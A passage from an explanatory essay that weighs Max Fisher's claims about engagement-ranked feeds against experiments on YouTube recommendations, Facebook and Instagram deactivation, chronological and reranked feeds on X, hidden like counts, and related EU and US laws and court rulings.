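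These findings are compatible because they use different comparisons. Recommendations can become slightly more extreme as a viewer follows them, as Haroon and colleagues found, and still be milder than what a committed viewer would pick. The 2023 experiment also overstates the role of the viewer's preferences. Suppose 3 of 30 suggested videos are far-right and a viewer watches only those three. Far-right videos would make up 100 percent of what the viewer watches, compared with 10 percent for an account choosing at random. The whole difference would be counted as the viewer's preference, even though YouTube suggested all three videos.

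The objection is weaker for people with moderate tastes. The experiment included 32 centrist histories, and accounts that started from them and followed recommendations stayed close to neutral. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that YouTube leads ordinary viewers toward extremism. However, the researchers limit it to the period after 2019, and nobody can rerun the test on the earlier system.

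### Whether slanted recommendations change opinions

Recommendations may change what people watch without changing what they think. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. In the first three, each person started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from sets of four suggestions. For some people, two suggestions in each set agreed with the last video and two opposed it, while for others, three agreed and one opposed.

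The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but had almost no effect on their opinions. Among people who already had strong views, the slanted version raised the share of liberal videos chosen by 6 percentage points for liberals and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. The slant detectably shifted policy opinions in only two of the groups, both in the same minimum-wage experiment, by 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments were large enough to detect fairly small effects.

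However, the slant made only a small difference to what each person saw. Over five videos, a change of 6 to 12 percentage points is about 0.3 to 0.6 of a video. Randomly assigning moderates a liberal or conservative first video did change their opinions, by up to two or three times the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect. So videos can persuade, at least for a short time, and the slant may have shown no effect partly because it changed so little of what people watched.

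A fourth experiment showed some participants a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that became steadily more extreme, and showed others a series that did not. Liu and colleagues found no substantial polarizing effect across the four experiments. They answer the objection that 23 minutes is too short by noting that the typical persuasion experiment in the same journal lasts 101 seconds, and that many of those do find effects. That is a good answer to the claim that a single evening on YouTube radicalizes people, but Fisher describes months of watching, often on subjects the researchers avoided for ethical reasons, such as white nationalism or vaccines. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out long-term effects or effects on a small, vulnerable group.

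All of these studies take the supply of videos as given. If recommendations reward creators for becoming more extreme, as Munger's argument about audience measurement suggests, even viewers who never click on a recommendation may see their favorite host get angrier. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) treats extremism as the product of what creators make and what audiences watch, with platforms influencing the incentives of both. That is probably a better approach than asking whether the algorithm or the user is to blame, because a viewer's preferences can be genuine and still depend on what YouTube has made it profitable to produce.

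### Facebook, free phones and forwarded messages

For Facebook, Fisher relies partly on the company's own researchers. He told Science Friday that internal reports leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen were "finding the exact same thing" as independent research. Independent research is much less unanimous than that, at least on YouTube. Fisher also quotes a line from the 2018 presentation about algorithms exploiting an attraction to divisiveness. It carries some weight because it came from people with access to Facebook's data, but it comes with no estimate of how many users became more hostile, or how much less hostile they would have been with a different feed.

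Fisher's most serious charge concerns violence in Myanmar. He first went there in 2014, when the country was opening up after a long military dictatorship. Most people were buying their first mobile phone, with Facebook's free app already installed, and many thought Facebook was the internet. Fisher says he then saw obscure hate groups reach huge audiences because the platform was boosting them, and saw mobs attack the Muslim minority. The companies received repeated warnings before the genocide of 2017.

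His account is strong evidence that Facebook carried incitement to a very large number of people, but it does not isolate the effect of the ranking. Cheap phones, free access and a new political opening all arrived within a few years of each other. A free, preinstalled Facebook with a chronological feed would also have given people who spread rumors their first mass audience. Isolating the ranking's effect would require a comparison like the one Milli and colleagues made on Twitter.

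Forwarded messages also make the feed's role harder to judge. A Times follow-up to the Brazil article, listed by the Berkman Klein Center's *On YouTube's Digital Playground* (2019), described a feedback loop of extremism and misinformation between YouTube and WhatsApp. WhatsApp has no engagement-ranked feed, so users forward messages themselves. A video that YouTube recommends to one person can end up in a family chat, and a link in the chat can send the whole family to YouTube. YouTube's ranking might start this chain of sharing or only extend one that people had already begun.

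Fisher answers those who blame local hatreds by quoting a Sri Lankan politician who compared the hatreds to germs and Facebook to the wind that spreads them. This is a good answer, because a hatred that stays in one village does less harm than one that reaches the whole country. But in Myanmar, free data, new phones and easy sharing also helped hatred spread, and a different ranking of posts would not have changed those.

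## Would turning off the algorithm help?

Fisher told MPR News that the experts he asked for solutions always gave some version of "turning it off", meaning the ranking algorithm and the counter showing how many people liked or shared a post. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, had also raised the idea. Fisher would leave the platforms, the phones and the sharing in place. In the book's closing pages, which Miller quotes, he accepts that the internet would be less engaging, but says there would be "fewer schoolteachers chased into hiding" and fewer families burned alive in their homes. Miller wished the cure "didn't feel quite so unlikely".

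Fisher also told Hickey that individuals should set fixed times for social media, turn their phone screens gray to make the apps less enticing, and watch YouTube in a private browser window so that it can't use their history. He said they should avoid posting in outrage, and above all avoid quoting someone's foolish post to mock it, because the likes would reinforce the habit.

But Fisher doesn't think individual restraint is enough. He compares telling people to delete their apps to telling the neighbors of a polluting factory to buy bottled water. Most people can't do without the platforms, and those who quit still live among people who haven't.

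He has little faith in the companies either. When the host of Science Friday doubted that they would accept any change that cost them money, Fisher agreed. He described two approaches to regulation. One treats social media like cigarettes, as harmful in itself, so the law can only make it harder to get. The other uses more precise rules to change the companies' incentives until they build something less harmful. Fisher said it was too early to know which was right, although his own proposal fits the second because it assumes the product can be made safer.

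### Leaving Facebook

Fisher's best-known evidence comes from people who left a platform altogether. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections and compared them with users who stayed. In Fisher's summary, leaving improved life satisfaction 25 to 40 percent as much as therapy does, and reduced polarization by about half as much as it rose in America from 1996 to 2018. He likens this to rolling back two decades of political division.

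The "half" comes from comparing two different indexes. The experiment's overall index of polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations, which is 42 percent of the 0.38 by which another index had risen over those years. The overall index also combined several measures. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) gives the earlier experiment's results separately. Polarization on issues fell by 0.10 standard deviations. Affective polarization, meaning dislike of people in the other party, fell by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no change.

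Fisher did tell Hickey that the result was about polarization on issues. But in the same answer he went from describing a fall equal to half of the historical rise to saying that people are "50 percent more polarized" than they would be without Facebook, a much larger claim. His book is also mainly about outrage and hostility between groups, where the experiment's evidence was weakest.

The 2020 experiment was far larger, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. Working with Meta, which owns both platforms, the researchers paid 27 percent of the participants to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest to stay off for only the first of those weeks. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

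This time, polarization on issues did not change measurably. The results rule out a change of more than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction, well below the 0.10 change in 2018. Affective polarization fell by 0.031 among people who left Facebook and 0.030 among those who left Instagram, but neither result met the standard of proof the researchers had set in advance. If the Facebook effect is real, it would undo about a year and a half of the rise in affective polarization, which has averaged 0.021 a year since 1978. As a possible explanation, Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have encountered politics everywhere during a presidential campaign. People who left Facebook also knew less about current news, although they may have become slightly better at rejecting false stories.

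Fisher's claim about happiness has better support. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), by the same team, reports that deactivation improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The average psychological intervention improves it by 0.27, so deactivating Facebook had about 22 percent of that effect and deactivating Instagram about 15 percent. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which reports an experiment during the 2022 French election, also pools the research on Facebook and finds an improvement of 0.05 standard deviations.

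These experiments may understate the effects of giving up social media entirely. People who left Facebook spent about ten more minutes a day on Instagram and other social apps, so many of them had replaced one ranked feed with another.

They may also be a poor guide to the countries that worry Fisher most. Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht (2024), in *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging*, note that when researchers repeated the Facebook experiment with Bosnians, Serbs and Croats, the effect on polarization reversed. They suggest the effect may depend on how segregated people's contacts are online compared with offline. In a town where everyone belongs to one ethnic group, Facebook may be the only place to meet anyone from another.

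### Switching to a chronological feed

Leaving Facebook removes friends, groups and news along with the algorithm's ranking. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested a change to the ranking alone. For three months around the 2020 election, some consenting users got a chronological feed while others kept the usual one. More than 23,000 people took part on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram.

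People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and fewer slurs, as Fisher would expect. But on both platforms they saw more political material and more material from untrustworthy sources, and their polarization and other political attitudes did not detectably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a similar result from an experiment that cut what 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third.

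Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues raised a serious objection to the first trial in a 2024 letter to *Science*. Around the election, Facebook turned on emergency measures, known internally as "break glass" measures, to hold back misinformation and incitement. Bagchi and colleagues argued that these measures changed the ranked feed during the trial. If so, the researchers compared the chronological feed with a milder algorithm than usual, and the difference on an ordinary day might be greater. Even compared with this milder feed, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts on Facebook, but attitudes did not change.

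Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) without the platform's help. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. X already let people choose their feed, and 24 percent had been using the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off. The table gives the change, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already had.

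| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the changes in the right-hand column is distinguishable from zero. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching it off moved people 0.02 in the same direction. The switching-off comparison included about three times as many people as the switching-on comparison, and its margin of error rules out a reversal even half as large as the shift from switching the algorithm on.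 Neither switch changed affective polarization.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in whom people follow. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists they did not follow, and some users began following them. Those activists' posts would then keep appearing in a chronological feed after the algorithm was turned off. The researchers checked what the chronological feeds of people newly exposed to the algorithm would contain, and found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

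The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers did not follow the same people through both switches, so they could only infer that the change in opinion lasts. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey missed, such as wanting more control.

The experiment supports Fisher's belief that ranking can change what people think, but weakens the case for his remedy. Switching the algorithm off may do little for someone who has spent years following the accounts it suggested, though it might do more for a newcomer. The change in opinion also differed from the one Fisher describes. People moved to the right, apparently much more among Republicans and independents than among Democrats, but they did not come to dislike the other party more. The experiment also took place on a platform whose owner's account had become unusually prominent.

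### Changing the ranking instead

A chronological feed removes engagement-based ranking, but the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues showed that it still contains hostile posts. A platform could instead keep ranking posts but optimize for something other than engagement.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of reordering feeds on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 users installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility toward the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some users and up for others.

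After ten days, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2 degrees warmer toward the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people whose feeds had not changed. Those who saw more felt about 2 degrees colder. This is the best direct evidence for Fisher's claim that feeds can make people more hostile to their opponents, because the researchers changed how prominent the posts were and measured the effect. The shift was small, though, and ten days is too short to show whether it would last or grow.

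Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months around the same election. They compared the platforms' normal feeds with five alternatives:

- One moved up posts that a classifier scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
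- A third replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected people in both parties to value.
- The last added news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets.

Together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has widened by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of widening. Only the alternative that moved down insults and outrage and the one that added news had statistically significant effects when considered separately. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

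The effect is about as large as the one from leaving Facebook in 2020, although the two teams used different indexes. It may be an underestimate, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and people kept their ordinary feeds on their phones. However, the last survey received only 3,739 responses, though 17,095 people had installed the extension. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropouts had biased the comparison, but even a slight bias would matter with an effect this small.

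Fisher doubts that companies would accept a less engaging product, but here the time people spent on the platforms changed little. They spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, which might matter to a company over a longer period. Unlike a chronological feed, this kind of ranking requires someone to decide which posts count as hostile or constructive.

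All these trials changed some people's feeds while everyone else kept writing for the normal ranking. Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if a whole platform changed its ranking, because creators would then have different incentives, but nobody has measured that effect.

### Hidden likes and a network without ranking

Fisher's other proposal, hiding like counts, has had less scrutiny. Instagram began testing it in several countries in 2019, and Facebook followed in Australia. In 2021 Meta made hiding the counts optional on both platforms. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said the change had affected how people felt and how much they used the app far less than the company had expected.

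But Instagram hid the counts only from other people. Users could still see how many likes their own posts received, which is the reward that Fisher worries about. Mosseri's remarks also don't show whether people posted with less outrage. A proper test would hide like counts from the people who wrote the posts and track what they wrote over the following months.

Larooij and Törnberg doubt that either proposal would be enough, because they blame reposting and following more than ranking. They tried six reforms on their simulated network, including a chronological feed and hidden counts of likes and followers. The chronological feed spread attention more evenly but gave extreme posts a greater advantage, and hiding the counts made little difference. Ranking that favored posts with appeal across party lines helped somewhat, which broadly matches what Stray and colleagues found among real people.

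The simulation can show that a mechanism could work, but it is a poor way to estimate how strong that mechanism is. The language models that stood in for users were trained partly on text from platforms that already rewarded outrage. Even without ranking, they may therefore have reproduced some of the behavior that Fisher attributes to it. The simulation also modeled whom users followed and what they shared, so it cannot show whether reading hostile posts makes a person more hostile.

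### What the law requires

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each feed that does not use profiling (personal data about the user's behavior or characteristics). This only partly meets Fisher's proposal, because users have to choose that version and a platform could comply by ranking posts by their general popularity. Most people may never choose it, since three-quarters of the X users whom Gauthier and colleagues recruited were on the ranked feed, which was the default. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations also broke the Act. That case is more about compulsive use, which Fisher also criticizes, than about outrage.

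American state laws come closer to what Fisher wants, but only for minors. Laws that New York and California passed in 2024 restrict feeds based on a young user's personal data unless a parent consents. California's also required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default, so it contained both halves of Fisher's proposal. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the California law stand but blocked the rule on like counts on free-speech grounds. Lawsuits over platform design have had mixed results. In February 2025 another appeals court rejected a lawsuit claiming that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize the gunman who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their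 products had addicted her as a child. Such verdicts give companies a financial reason to change their designs, as in the second approach Fisher described, but none of these laws or rulings switches off engagement-based ranking for adults.
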